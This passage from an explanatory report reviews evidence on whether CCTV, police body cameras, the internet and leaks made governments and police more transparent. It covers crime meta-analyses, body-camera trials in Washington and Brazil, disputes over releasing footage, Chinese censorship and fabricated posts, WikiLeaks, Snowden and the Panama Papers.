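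In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues combined 76 studies, 34 of them British, that had measured crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the area with cameras and in a comparison area without them. The average result was a ratio of 1.14, which means that if crime in the comparison area stays at 100, crime under the cameras falls from 100 to about 88. *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, the College of Policing's summary for British police, reports this as a 13 percent fall in crime. Crime fell by 37 percent in car parks and 12 percent in residential areas. There was no significant effect in town and city centres, where Britain had put many of its cameras, or on violent crime anywhere. *CCTV*, by Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), converts the same ratios by another method and reports falls of 10 percent overall and 39 percent in car parks, so the percentages are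 approximate.

Car parks suit cameras partly because they are small and have few ways in and out, so an operator can follow someone through them. Stealing a car also takes some planning, and a thief who plans can take a camera into account, while a drunk man starting a fight outside a pub probably won't. But car crime costs less than violence. Gill and Spriggs valued the crimes Hawkeye had prevented at 67 pence for every pound spent, and only the car parks that started with the most crime repaid their cost. Armitage pointed to street lighting as a cheaper alternative, since a Home Office review of it had found a 20 percent fall in crime.

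By the scale set out earlier, Maclean was partly right. Cameras measurably reduced some kinds of crime, but most crime remained. His promise that the evidence would be "clear to see" was less accurate. In 2007 the Home Office and the police chiefs' association admitted that recording quality varied greatly, and cited anecdotal evidence that more than 80 percent of the footage reaching the police was "far from ideal" (quoted in Squires).

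### Who was watching

Researchers call it active monitoring when people watch the cameras live, and passive monitoring when the cameras only record for later viewing. In the 2019 review, crime fell 15 percent under active monitoring. Passive systems had a ratio of 1.02, where 1 means no effect, and the difference was too small to count.

The obvious explanation is that a camera can't do anything about a crime until one person sees the picture and another turns up. Both steps often failed. Six of the 13 control rooms that Gill and Spriggs studied had nobody on duty for part of the day. Some cameras moved on a preset tour, so staff searching the tape for an incident found that the camera had turned away halfway through. Others did not work properly under street lighting after dark. Operators needed someone to tell them where to look, but few people did, apart from shopkeepers and publicans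 with radio links. Gaffney and colleagues report that some control rooms had no direct line to the police, so operators who saw a crime in progress had to dial 999 and wait like anyone else. Each new camera produced more pictures without a matching increase in people to look at them, and some police officers complained of being "imaged out" because somebody had to sit through all the film.

However, Piza and colleagues found no British study of passive cameras, and crime fell more under British schemes, by about 18 percent, than under those in other countries. Some of the apparent benefit of active monitoring may therefore come from something else about British schemes. No one randomly assigned operators to some cameras and not to others. The account from the control rooms still makes it likely that active monitoring matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

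Software that recognises faces or unusual behaviour is an obvious remedy. As early as 1998, Brin mentioned a British trial in which 140 cameras compared pedestrians' faces with pictures of known criminals. The 2019 review covered schemes only up to 2017, and a Victorian Government summary of it for Australian councils noted that nobody had yet tested how well the newer monitoring technologies worked.

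Software could clearly take over some of the watching. But wanted people are rare among passers-by, as spies are among employees, so even an accurate system could raise many false alerts. An operator could rule out some of them by comparing two photographs before sending anyone. Software also doesn't help an operator who can reach the police only through the public emergency number. A fair test would have to compare crime in places with and without the software, since a count of matches or arrests would be weak evidence of whether crime fell.

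### Where the crime went

Researchers found that CCTV had displaced crime to neighbouring areas in six of the 50 studies in the 2019 review where they could check for this. Critics often say that cameras only displace crime, which would mean that offenders had adapted with little effort. In 15 of the 50, according to the POP Center's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, a guide for American police, crime fell in the neighbouring areas too, perhaps because offenders didn't know exactly where the cameras' view ended.

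So offenders responded to cameras by moving elsewhere less often than the critics assume. But the figure has limits, because where cameras did not reduce crime there was nothing to displace, and a study that covers only the next few streets will miss a thief who goes across town or takes up another kind of crime. Gill and Spriggs found three clear cases of displacement. In one scheme overall crime moved into the surrounding area, in another burglary did, and in a third car crime moved into the gaps between the cameras.

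Offenders adapted more by getting used to the cameras. Armitage collected several studies in which the benefit faded, after about eight months for car crime in one and about 12 months on the London Underground in another. One explanation is that much of the effect was bluff. In the northern English town of Burnley, crime began to fall about a month before the cameras went up, and elsewhere some offences fell most after installation but before the system was switched on. A camera that isn't running can deter a thief who thinks it is, just as a dummy lie detector can get a confession. But the belief needs reinforcing, and several researchers found that the effect lasted longer where the authorities kept publicising their successes.

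### Cameras on police officers

In 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an 18-year-old Black man. The police said it was self-defence, some witnesses said it was not, and the officer had no camera. Brown's mother asked legislators to let body cameras be "a voice of truth and transparency", and President Barack Obama made them central to his plans for police reform. By 2016 nearly half of America's 15,000 or so police agencies had some, including 80 percent of the largest, and over a decade the Justice Department paid more than $184 million for them, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica.

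Shira Scheindlin, a federal judge in New York, had already set out the reasoning in 2013, when she ordered the city's police to try cameras after ruling that their stop-and-frisk searches were unconstitutional. She expected that cameras would make an objective record of each stop, that officers and the people they stopped would behave better if they knew they were being filmed, and that complaints would no longer come down to one person's word against another's. Her reasoning combined a prediction about how people behave in front of a camera with a separate one about who can find out afterwards what happened.

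### The Washington trial

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports the largest test of the first prediction, which took place in Washington, DC. The researchers worked with the city's police to assign cameras by lottery to 1,189 officers and leave 1,035 without them. They held a separate lottery in each of the seven police districts so that the two groups would be alike. For each district they counted events in the first 212 days after the cameras arrived. They published their analysis plan before they saw any results, which stopped them from choosing a flattering method later.

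Officers mostly followed their lottery assignments. Those assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, against 14 for those not assigned them, a few of whom had got one anyway. The researchers found no statistically significant change in anything they measured. Their best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 87, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints from the public rose by 57 per 1,000 officers, which could also be due to chance. Arrests for disorderly conduct and the way prosecutors and courts dealt with cases did not change significantly either.

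The trial has several limits. It measured force from officers' own reports, so if cameras made them report incidents they used to leave out, a real fall in violence might not show. The trial covered one city and ended in December 2016, when the police gave cameras to the remaining officers because the law now required it (The Lab @ DC's *About The Approach*), which ruled out a longer comparison. Passers-by were also already filming the police with phones, which may have hidden some of the body cameras' effect, although the cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer people are around to film.

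The most serious objection is that officers without cameras worked beside officers who had them on about a third of calls. If a colleague's camera restrained everyone present, both groups would have improved and the gap between them would have shrunk. Yokum and colleagues found no change in force or complaints in either group after the cameras were introduced. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the lottery comparison, but it would probably have shown a large improvement if there had been one.

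### Trials that disagree

Other studies show similar results, but with some signs of an effect. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, combined 30 studies and found 17 percent fewer complaints against officers with cameras. Use of force fell by 7 percent, which could easily be due to chance. They could not tell whether complaints fell because officers behaved better or because people who knew they had been filmed held back complaints that were false or that they expected to lose. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras, and found that force fell by 11 percent and complaints by 18 percent, but neither fall was statistically significant. They suggest that using software to process the footage might measure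 what officers do more completely than existing data. Cameras can apparently also make things worse, as *Body-worn Cameras*, on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions list of rated programmes, marks an Australian trial as having had negative effects on both force and complaints.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a 2018 trial in the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina, in which 150 officers wore cameras for about three months and 295 did not. Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Technology* that police were 61 percent less likely to use force on dispatches where at least one officer had a camera. They also wrote fuller reports and recorded 69 percent more domestic violence, presumably because it was harder to ignore on film.

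Barbosa and colleagues think earlier trials missed such effects because of their design. Officers usually work in pairs, so when more than half of them have cameras, as in most trials, few calls go unfilmed. Comparing individual officers further blurs the difference between filmed and unfilmed calls. The Brazilian trial therefore gave cameras to only a third of the officers. If officers pair up at random, the chance that neither has a camera is two-thirds times two-thirds, or four in nine, so roughly half of all calls are filmed. The researchers then compared calls instead of officers.

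This is a better design, but it doesn't fully explain why force did not fall in either group in Washington. Conditions in Brazil probably account for some of the difference. Santa Catarina has twice the murder rate of the United States, and within the state cameras had the largest effect in the areas where police had been using force most. The state's officers also had reason to expect that someone would review the footage. Lum and colleagues suspected that cameras reduce force more where officers can't choose when to record, but Washington had strict recording rules, which its officers largely followed. In a trial in Rio de Janeiro, by contrast, officers recorded hardly anything. Cameras probably restrain police in some places, but a department cannot be sure they will.

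### Who holds the footage

The second prediction, that people outside the police would find out what happened, depends on who can see the video. ProPublica identified 101 killings by American police in June 2022 and confirmed that body-camera video existed for 79. More than a year later, the authorities or the families had released video of 33. ProPublica then requested the other 46. Agencies refused or did not answer in 26 cases, asked for fees of $19 to nearly $16,000 in 14, and provided the video free in six.

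These figures cover a single month, and unreleased film may still have reached prosecutors or the victim's relatives. Police can also have good reasons to withhold film, such as the privacy of people in it or an ongoing investigation. But whether film was released depended much more on local rules than on the facts of each case. Fourteen of the killings happened in places where a law or department policy required release. Akron, Ohio, published film from eight officers within a week of their shooting Jayland Walker, because a city law required it. In 2015, after an officer shot Walter Scott in the back, South Carolina became the first state to require body cameras, but the same law exempted the footage from public disclosure. New York's police promised in 2020 to publish film of serious incidents within 30 days, but did so for only two of 380 incidents over roughly the next three years.

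A ProPublica investigation published in December 2023 traced the handling of the first killing that New York police officers recorded on body cameras. In 2017 officers went to check on Miguel Richards, who was standing still in his bedroom with a small knife, and shot him about 15 minutes later. The department released an edited video that ended as the officers fired, and the commissioner praised their restraint. The rest of the footage came out only after a lawsuit. It shows officers handcuffing the dying man, and more than three minutes pass before anyone gives him first aid. The department's own investigators had watched the full footage. They called the shooting justified but recommended discipline because Richards had been contained and posed no immediate danger. The commissioner overruled them and took three vacation days from each officer for stopping for pizza on the way.

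Delaying the release of footage can protect officers from discipline as effectively as refusing to release it. After an officer killed Kawaski Trawick in the Bronx in 2019, the city's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against the police, asked repeatedly for the footage. The board received it in January 2021, after more than a year and a half, but state law allows only 18 months to bring a disciplinary case. The police judge who heard the case had "serious doubts" about the officer's decisions but recommended no punishment because the charges were too late. The board found that in nearly one in five of its requests, the department had said no footage existed when it did. When the board had footage, it was about twice as likely to be able to decide a case on the facts.

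Cameras can even help people deceive. New York's rules allowed officers facing a complaint to watch the footage before giving their account, so an officer who meant to lie could first learn which lies it would expose. This weakened the independent check on officers' accounts that Scheindlin had wanted.

Footage has sometimes contradicted police accounts, as its supporters hoped. In 2015 a Cincinnati officer who had killed a driver at a traffic stop said that his life had been in danger. His own camera showed no such danger, and prosecutors charged him with murder but dropped the case after two mistrials. In Philadelphia in August 2023, police said that a man had lunged at officers with a weapon before one of them shot him. The district attorney released footage of the man sitting in his car and charged the officer with murder. In Memphis in January 2023, officers beat Tyre Nichols to death.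 Some had taken off their cameras, and others knew they were being filmed. After a public outcry, the city's police released the footage, which contradicted their first account, and five officers faced state and federal charges.

The promise of transparency was therefore partly kept, most fully where the police did not have sole control of the footage. In Chicago the civilian oversight board can log in to the footage directly and regularly publishes it, and its investigators have used it to get officers dismissed. This is a modest version of Brin's second city, while Minneapolis was nearer to the first. In 2017 body cameras in Minneapolis filmed an officer, Derek Chauvin, kneeling on a handcuffed woman's neck for nearly five minutes and, three months later, on a 14-year-old boy's neck for 15. His supervisors could see both videos and cleared him. The public saw them only in April 2023, on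 a judge's order, nearly three years after Chauvin killed George Floyd in the same way while a teenager filmed him on her phone.

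## The internet, censorship and leaked state secrets

Darnella Frazier, the teenager who filmed George Floyd's death, posted the video on Facebook within hours, and the Minneapolis police could not stop her. In the 1990s many people expected the internet to let citizens everywhere publish this freely, so that no state could control what its people read or said. From about 2006, others predicted that digital leaks would make governments lose control of their own files.

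### Reagan, Clinton and a trade bill

On 13 June 1989, five months after leaving office, Ronald Reagan gave the Churchill Lecture at the Guildhall in London. The catalogue entry for a radio recording, LBC/IRN's *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London* (1989), gives its title as "The Triumph of Freedom". Nine days before the lecture, the Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing, and Reagan strongly supported the students. In the lecture's best-known line, quoted in Turner's *Machine Politics* (2019), he predicted that "the Goliath of totalitarianism will be brought down by the David of the microchip". He said technology would make it "increasingly difficult for the state to control" the information its people received.

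Communist governments in Eastern Europe began to fall within months, and many people took this as confirmation of Reagan's prediction. Their fall is weak evidence for the microchip's role, because the World Wide Web did not open to the public until 1991 and few households in the Soviet bloc had a computer. Western radio and television did reach them, so Reagan has a better case if his "communications revolution" includes broadcasting.

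On 8 March 2000, in his *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, President Bill Clinton asked Congress to grant China permanent normal trading status. American firms needed this to benefit fully from the market opening China had promised in order to join the World Trade Organization. "In the new century, liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem," he said. He acknowledged that China was trying to crack down on the internet, wished it "Good luck!" and compared the attempt to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

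Clinton argued that most Chinese people had once depended on the state for their jobs, homes, schools and newspapers, and that trade would move them into private firms and leave the government with "fewer instruments" of control. By 2005 China would also abolish its tariffs on information technology, making phones and computers cheaper. He acknowledged that WTO membership would not "create a free society in China overnight" or guarantee political reform. But he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand", and he took the crackdown on the internet as proof of how much it threatened the government. That reasoning treats censorship as a sign that the forecast is coming true, which makes it hard to see what could have counted against it.

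Clinton was trying to win votes for a bill, which Congress passed later that year, so the speech is a poor guide to what he really expected. His forecast that China would have more than 20 million internet addresses by the end of 2000, up from 9 million, was about right. Official figures put the number of users at about 22 million. China now has more than 1.1 billion users.

### A common belief and its critics

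Turner, who teaches communication at Stanford, traces the belief to the 1930s, when many Americans blamed radio and newsreels for Hitler's hold over the Germans. If broadcasting to millions helped dictators, then media that let people talk to each other ought to hurt them. The idea passed from wartime advisers to early computer scientists, then to the 1960s counterculture, and then to Silicon Valley. By 1989, Turner writes, "most everyone" thought Reagan was right.

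Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements that 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. A professor and 65 students chose them, so they can't be used to estimate what share of people were optimists, but they do show the range of opinion. The database records the writer Douglas Rushkoff's view that a hundred million people talking through computers would be "impossible to control". The journalist Parker Barss Donham more cautiously expected the contest between censors and those who evade them to "ebb and flow", but had a hunch that the evaders would have the advantage in the long run.

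Christopher Kedzie, a doctoral fellow at the RAND Graduate School, argued in a 1995 paper excerpted by Elon University that citizens could now broadcast abuses to the world, which could then put pressure on repressive governments "unable to hide their misdeeds as successfully as before". His claim allows that such governments could still hide a good deal.

The published record contains fewer dissenters, but they were not obscure. Tom Maddox wrote in the *Wilson Quarterly* in 1994 that "the machines will grow stronger, as will marketers and governments" (Elon University). Mark Poster, a humanities professor in California, warned that corporations and the nation state would shape the internet in their own interests unless people made a successful political effort. Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent the form of encryption that online commerce relies on, told a Senate subcommittee that cryptography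 would make up for only part of the privacy people had already lost (Elon University).

*Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas, 2003) was the first systematic criticism of the idea that the internet would bring down authoritarian governments. It studied eight authoritarian countries, including China, Cuba, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and concluded that the internet did not necessarily threaten their governments. Some uses challenged the authorities, but others strengthened them. In Cuba, for example, the state steered most people towards a national network with approved content. Kalathil and Boas complained that optimists rarely explained how the internet would bring a government down, relied on a few striking protests, and assumed that the network would stay as hard to control as it had been for its first users. They also quoted the journalist Robert Wright, who had written that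 resistance to the internet's political logic would in all probability be plainly futile "within a decade or two". This is one of the few forecasts with a deadline, which has now passed even if we count from 2003.

### How a state filters a network

Many technologists shared the reasoning of John Gilmore, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He said, "The Internet treats censorship as though it were a malfunction and routes around it." *Censorship 2000* (Barlow, 2000) used the line as an epigraph. The claim has some basis in engineering, because computers on the internet break each message into small packets, and the machines that pass them along, called routers, can send packets by another path if one link fails.

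Internet traffic can route around censorship only if there is another path. Nearly all traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through a small number of gateways run by state-controlled companies. People outside China call the censorship system at these gateways the Great Firewall.

- When someone looks up the address of a blocked site, the system sends back a false answer before the real one arrives.
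- It discards traffic to and from numerical addresses on a blacklist.
- It reads the unencrypted parts of a connection, and if it finds a forbidden name, it sends both computers a forged message telling them to hang up.

A user can get round all this with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the traffic and sends it through a computer abroad. The authorities block VPNs as well, though never all of them. Censorship is easier inside China, because the law makes companies responsible for what their users post, and the companies employ large teams to delete banned posts.

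Other governments have cut off internet access altogether. In January 2011 Egypt ordered its few large internet providers to disconnect during mass protests, and most of the country went offline within minutes. President Hosni Mubarak still resigned two weeks later. Shutdowns have since become routine. Access Now, a campaign group, counted 296 of them in 54 countries in 2024.

### Fear, friction and flooding

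China's internet filters have always let some banned material through. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that this is one reason they work. She divides censorship methods into three types.

Fear means threatening people with punishment for what they write or read. Early in January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about a new virus. Roberts thinks governments use fear mostly against journalists, activists and others with an audience, because threats make ordinary users angry and curious. Roberts tested this by comparing pairs of social media users who had written almost the same post, where censors deleted one and missed the other. The users whose posts were deleted went on to write more about the subject.

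Friction means making information slow, awkward or expensive to reach. A blocked page may look like a bad connection, and a VPN takes money and time. Roberts compares friction to a tax. Determined people can still reach the information, but most people have little interest in politics on an ordinary day and will read something else.

Flooding means putting out so much other material that people don't notice the important item or can't tell it from the rest. It doesn't require keeping the facts secret.

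Roberts's account also predicts when censorship will fail. Friction depends on low demand, so it should weaken when people suddenly want something they are used to having. In September 2014, China blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, and Roberts and William Hobbs found that the block led millions of people to get VPNs. Users who had shown no interest in politics then joined Twitter and Facebook and began reading blocked Wikipedia pages on political subjects. The same thing happened on a larger scale in early 2020, as people looked for news of the coronavirus. Neither episode brought lasting freedom, but both suggest that censors have less room for sudden moves than their technical power implies.

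Roberts had earlier worked with Gary King and Jennifer Pan on what the censors delete. In a study published in *Science* in 2014, the three opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, submitted posts on randomly assigned subjects and watched from computers around the world which ones disappeared. They also set up their own social media site inside China, bought the censorship software that real sites used and asked the supplier's customer service how to use it. Criticism of leaders and policies usually survived, but posts about protests and other collective action usually did not, even when they supported the government. The government could learn from the criticism which local officials were unpopular. China has since tightened its controls, and criticism that was safe in 2013 may not be now.

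### Fabricated posts

People in China had long believed that the government paid large numbers of commenters, nicknamed the "50-cent party" after the supposed fee for each post, to argue with its critics online. Researchers got a way to check in 2014, when an anonymous blogger published leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the south-eastern province of Jiangxi. The emails included copies of posts that workers had sent the office as proof that they had done the job.

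King, Pan and Roberts analysed the archive in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017). The archive contained 43,757 such posts from 2013 and 2014. More than 99 percent came from staff at over 200 government offices, such as the local tax bureau, and there was no sign that anyone paid them by the post. Hardly any argued with critics or defended the government against a particular charge. About 80 percent were what the researchers called cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary heroes or cheerful remarks about the country's future. The posts came in bursts, often when officials feared unrest, as after riots in Xinjiang in June 2013.

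From this one district, the researchers estimated that officials across China write about 448 million such posts a year, or roughly one in every 178 on commercial social media sites. The national figure is a large extrapolation, since it assumes that other places behave much as Zhanggong does. To check their method, the researchers used the leaked posts to identify likely government commenters elsewhere and sent them a friendly message asking whether they had done this kind of work. More than half said yes, about the same share as among the Zhanggong accounts already known to belong to government commenters.

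Fabricated posts are deception in this report's sense, because readers are meant to believe that ordinary citizens wrote them. The forecasters of the 1990s expected the state to lose its power to withhold facts, but few of them considered that officials could use the same open channels to pose as the public. Roberts and colleagues think the posts are meant to change the subject until the moment passes, which doesn't require persuading anybody.

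### Free access for students in Beijing

If censorship works mainly because most people don't look for forbidden information, removing the barrier should make little difference. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, gave a randomly chosen group free use of a tool that bypassed the firewall, and followed all the students for 18 months.

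Chen and Yang gave students in China a free tool for bypassing internet censorship, but nearly half of them did not use it. Among those who did, almost none spent time on the foreign news sites that China blocks. For a few months, Chen and Yang also gave some of the students quizzes with cash prizes, with answers that could be found in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped, and some paid to keep the tool when free access ended.

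The students who had been paid to read also became more pessimistic about China's economy, trusted the government less and were more likely to plan to leave the country. They knew more about events that the domestic press had suppressed, but passed only a little of this on to their roommates. When Chen and Yang put the low demand for uncensored news and its limited spread into a simple model, censorship survived even if many people got uncensored access.

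The experiment has limits. The subjects were students at a good university in the capital, most of the outcomes are answers to survey questions, and the *New York Times* is a single source with its own slant. It still answers one of Kalathil and Boas's complaints, that the optimists never specified how the internet would produce political change. For Clinton's forecast to come true, people must get access, use it to read about politics, change their minds, tell others and then act. The experiment suggests that the information does change minds, but that the process usually stops before people read it.

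*Freedom on the Net 2025*, by the American organisation Freedom House, found that internet freedom worldwide had declined for the fifteenth year in a row. It gives each of 72 countries a score out of 100 based on access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. China and Myanmar shared the lowest score, 9. The scores are expert judgements, so a change of a point or two means little, but fifteen consecutive declines are unlikely to be due to chance.

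Under the rule for scoring forecasts, Clinton's forecast about China has failed. Chinese people have used the internet widely for far more than ten years, and the state controls what they see more tightly than it did in 2000. Reagan's general claim has also failed, whatever part broadcasting played in 1989.

Kedzie was partly right. In August 2018 Chinese officials told a United Nations committee that there were no re-education camps for Muslims in Xinjiang. Two months later, after former detainees had spoken to reporters abroad and images of the sites had circulated, the government began calling them vocational training centres. In November 2019 an international group of journalists published a leaked manual that told staff how to prevent escapes. The government had failed to hide the camps, but it faced less pressure than Kedzie expected. Several Western governments imposed sanctions, but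 in October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17 against holding a debate on Xinjiang.

### Two theories of leaks

Julian Assange, an Australian programmer, founded WikiLeaks in 2006 to publish documents from anonymous sources. In essays he posted online that November and December, including *Conspiracy as Governance*, he explained that he hoped leaks would do more than inform the public.

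Assange claimed that an unjust government must hide its plans because people would resist if they knew them. He therefore treated it as a conspiracy, which he pictured as nails hammered into a board with twine looped between them. The nails are people and the twine is their communication. The group takes in information, works on it together, and makes decisions. An opponent could remove some of the people, but Assange thought it better to attack their communication.

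1. Leaks make members afraid that anything they write may become public.
2. They write less down, share it with fewer people and suspect each other.
3. The organisation pays what he calls a "secrecy tax", since its members now know less and coordinate badly.
4. It makes worse decisions and loses power to more open rivals, which have less to hide and so lose less from a leak.

Assange's forecast differs from the claim that secrecy will end, because he would count it as a success if officials kept every secret from then on, as long as keeping them made the organisation stupid. He also predicted which organisations would suffer most, and that part looks doubtful. Leaks require insiders who object and a press that can publish what they bring. Both are more common in the United States than in Russia or North Korea, so leaks may do the most damage to fairly open governments.

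Peter Swire, an American privacy lawyer, made a more conventional forecast in a 2015 article for Just Security, arguing that the "half-life of secrets" was falling. American rules are based on the assumption that agencies can keep secrets for 25 years or more, but he expected many important ones to come out within months or a few years. Swire had sat on the panel that President Barack Obama appointed to review surveillance after the leaks by Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA).

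Swire gave three reasons why secrets have become harder to keep. First, computing makes it easy to copy and publish files, and lets outsiders piece small clues together, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites. The second reason is the people who run the computers. No one Swire met in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90 percent of its staff would. Third, spying has changed. In the Cold War, American agencies could listen to separate Soviet systems from outside, often with help from a few trusted phone companies. Now their targets use the same phones and software as everyone else, and agencies break into systems whose owners may notice. Swire concluded that officials should apply a "front-page test" before approving an operation, asking how it would look in a newspaper.

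Swire's half-life metaphor has an exact meaning in physics. If secrets have a half-life of H years, the chance that one survives for t years is 0.5^(t/H). With a half-life of 25 years, about 76 percent of secrets would last a decade. With a half-life of five years, only 25 percent would. Swire gave no figure for either period, and one would be very hard to produce because outsiders cannot count the secrets that are still safe. One of his main examples also fits poorly, because an agency can lose a secret to a foreign government without the public learning it. In the 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, hackers took records on 22 million people but did not publish them.

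### What followed the 2010 releases

In 2010 WikiLeaks published several hundred thousand documents that Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied from a classified network. They included a video of an American helicopter crew killing civilians in Baghdad, military logs from two wars, and 251,287 diplomatic cables.

Many commentators announced a new era, but Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of government secrecy, argued in *WikiLeaks: The Illusion of Transparency* (2012) that people overstated the size of the leaks and overlooked how much has to happen between a leak and a reform. Official figures support him on size. Fewer than half of the cables, about 117,000, were classified. The office that oversees American classification counted some 77 million decisions to classify information in the 2010 financial year, or about 650 for each classified cable in the leak. That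 total includes many trivial emails, but it covers only one year, while the cables covered several decades.

Alasdair Roberts also pointed out that WikiLeaks depended on companies that were free to drop it. Amazon stopped hosting its site, and PayPal, Visa and MasterCard stopped handling donations. Assange said in October 2011 that the blockade had cut the group's revenue by 95 percent, and he suspended publishing to raise money. But the companies could not withdraw the cables, which were by then online in full. Swire was right that gatekeepers can now rarely prevent publication, but they can still make it hard for an organisation to keep operating.

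The expected outrage did not arrive either. In polls, most Americans disapproved of the release. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, called it embarrassing and awkward but thought the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest". Candid diplomats suffered most. The US ambassador to Mexico resigned after his criticisms of the Mexican army became public, and Ecuador expelled the US ambassador there. Both had been giving honest private advice, although the theory behind the leaks was aimed at conspiracies.

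The government's first reaction was nonetheless close to what Assange had predicted. After the attacks of September 2001, investigators had blamed agencies for hoarding information, and the State Department had put its cables on a network that the military could read. In late 2010 the department disconnected its cables from that network, and the Pentagon restricted the copying of files onto discs and memory sticks. Some analysts could then see less, but no one has shown that this made American policy worse, which is the most important part of Assange's theory.

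In October 2011 Obama ordered every agency that handled classified information to set up an insider-threat programme to detect employees who might leak. The programmes monitor computer use and train staff to report colleagues who behave oddly. The intelligence agencies also added a question about leaks to their polygraph tests. These measures have missed some large leaks. Snowden copied his files after the order, from an NSA site in Hawaii that had not yet installed the latest monitoring software. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Air National Guard, was found to have posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group. Supervisors had caught him looking at material he didn't need, and some of them had failed to report it.

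Prosecution of leakers has become harsher. Obama's Justice Department charged eight people under the Espionage Act or similar laws for giving information to the press, more than all earlier administrations combined. A military court sentenced Manning to 35 years, but Obama commuted the sentence after she had served seven. Teixeira received 15 years. Assange spent five years in a British prison fighting extradition, then pleaded guilty to one charge in June 2024 and went home to Australia. It is hard to measure how many leaks this has prevented, but reporters told the Committee to Protect Journalists in 2013 that officials had become afraid to talk to them, even about unclassified subjects.

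Officials have also learned to leave fewer records. In March 2025 the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, set up a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in which senior officials discussed air strikes on Yemen. He set some of the messages to delete themselves after a week and others after four. American cyber-security officials had recommended encrypted apps a few months earlier because Chinese hackers had broken into phone companies, but this was no reason to delete the messages, and federal law requires officials to keep records of government business. The public knows about the group only because Waltz added the editor of *The Atlantic* by mistake. Swire could count this as another secret that lasted barely a week, but it also shows that a record can be deleted before anyone has the chance to leak it.

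### Snowden and the Panama Papers

Two later leaks did force change, and are the best evidence against Alasdair Roberts's scepticism. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and added "not wittingly". On 5 June the *Guardian* published a secret court order from Snowden's files that required the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls, which clearly contradicted Clapper's testimony.

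Obama's review panel, which included Swire, reported that the phone records had not been essential to preventing any attack. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme was illegal, and in June Congress ended the bulk collection. Later that year the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of Snowden's files. Other programmes that he exposed continued, and Congress renewed the law behind the largest of them in 2018 and 2024. Clapper was never charged, and Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013.

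The case also gives Swire some support. The NSA began collecting the phone records in 2001, *USA Today* described the programme in 2006, and the government confirmed it in 2013. An earlier programme, SHAMROCK, took longer to come out. The NSA and its predecessor read international telegrams with the cable companies' help from 1945, and the public did not learn of it for 30 years. But the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged cipher machines to other governments, for decades before journalists published the full story in 2020. A few cases cannot establish a half-life for secrets, though Swire's claim is plausible for programmes that affect millions of citizens and need many technicians.

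The Panama Papers were 11.5 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. An anonymous source gave them to a German newspaper, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Several hundred reporters in about 80 countries worked on them in secret for a year and published together in April 2016. Iceland's prime minister stepped down within days. Pakistan's supreme court removed the country's prime minister the following year. By 2021 governments had recovered more than $1.36 billion in taxes and penalties, by the consortium's count.

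In *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2019) matched 338 listed companies to names in the Panama Papers and found that the leak reduced their combined market value by about $174 billion. Investors evidently thought that secret offshore companies had been valuable, whether for avoiding tax or for paying bribes, and that the leak had made them less useful.

Both leaks differed from the cables in ways that help to explain their effects. They showed specific conduct that a court, tax office or parliament could stop, and journalists had spent months finding it before anyone published it. Most of the cables showed diplomats saying in private roughly what their government said in public. Leaks seem to matter most when they reveal a lie or a crime to someone with the authority to act, and such leaks are rarer than forecasters assumed.

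Mossack Fonseca closed in 2018, but the consortium's next big leak from the offshore industry, the Pandora Papers of 2021, showed that some of the firm's clients had moved to another provider. The European Union responded to the Panama Papers by requiring its members to open their registers of company owners to the public, but its highest court ended general access in November 2022 on privacy grounds. The United States passed a law in 2021 that required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, but the Treasury exempted all American companies in March 2025.

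## Social media and real names

The public registers of company owners rested on the assumption that people behave better when others know who they are. Mark Zuckerberg applied the same idea to everyone. Zimmer (2010) quotes him, from David Kirkpatrick's book *The Facebook Effect*, as saying that the days of showing one image to colleagues and another to friends were "probably coming to an end pretty quickly". He added, "Having two identities for yourself is an example of a lack of integrity."

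Facebook required members to use their real names, reasoning that people who show the same page to their boss, mother and friends can't easily tell each of them a different story. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* quotes Richard Allan, Facebook's policy director for Europe, defending the rule on the ground that fake accounts threatened "the integrity of our whole system".

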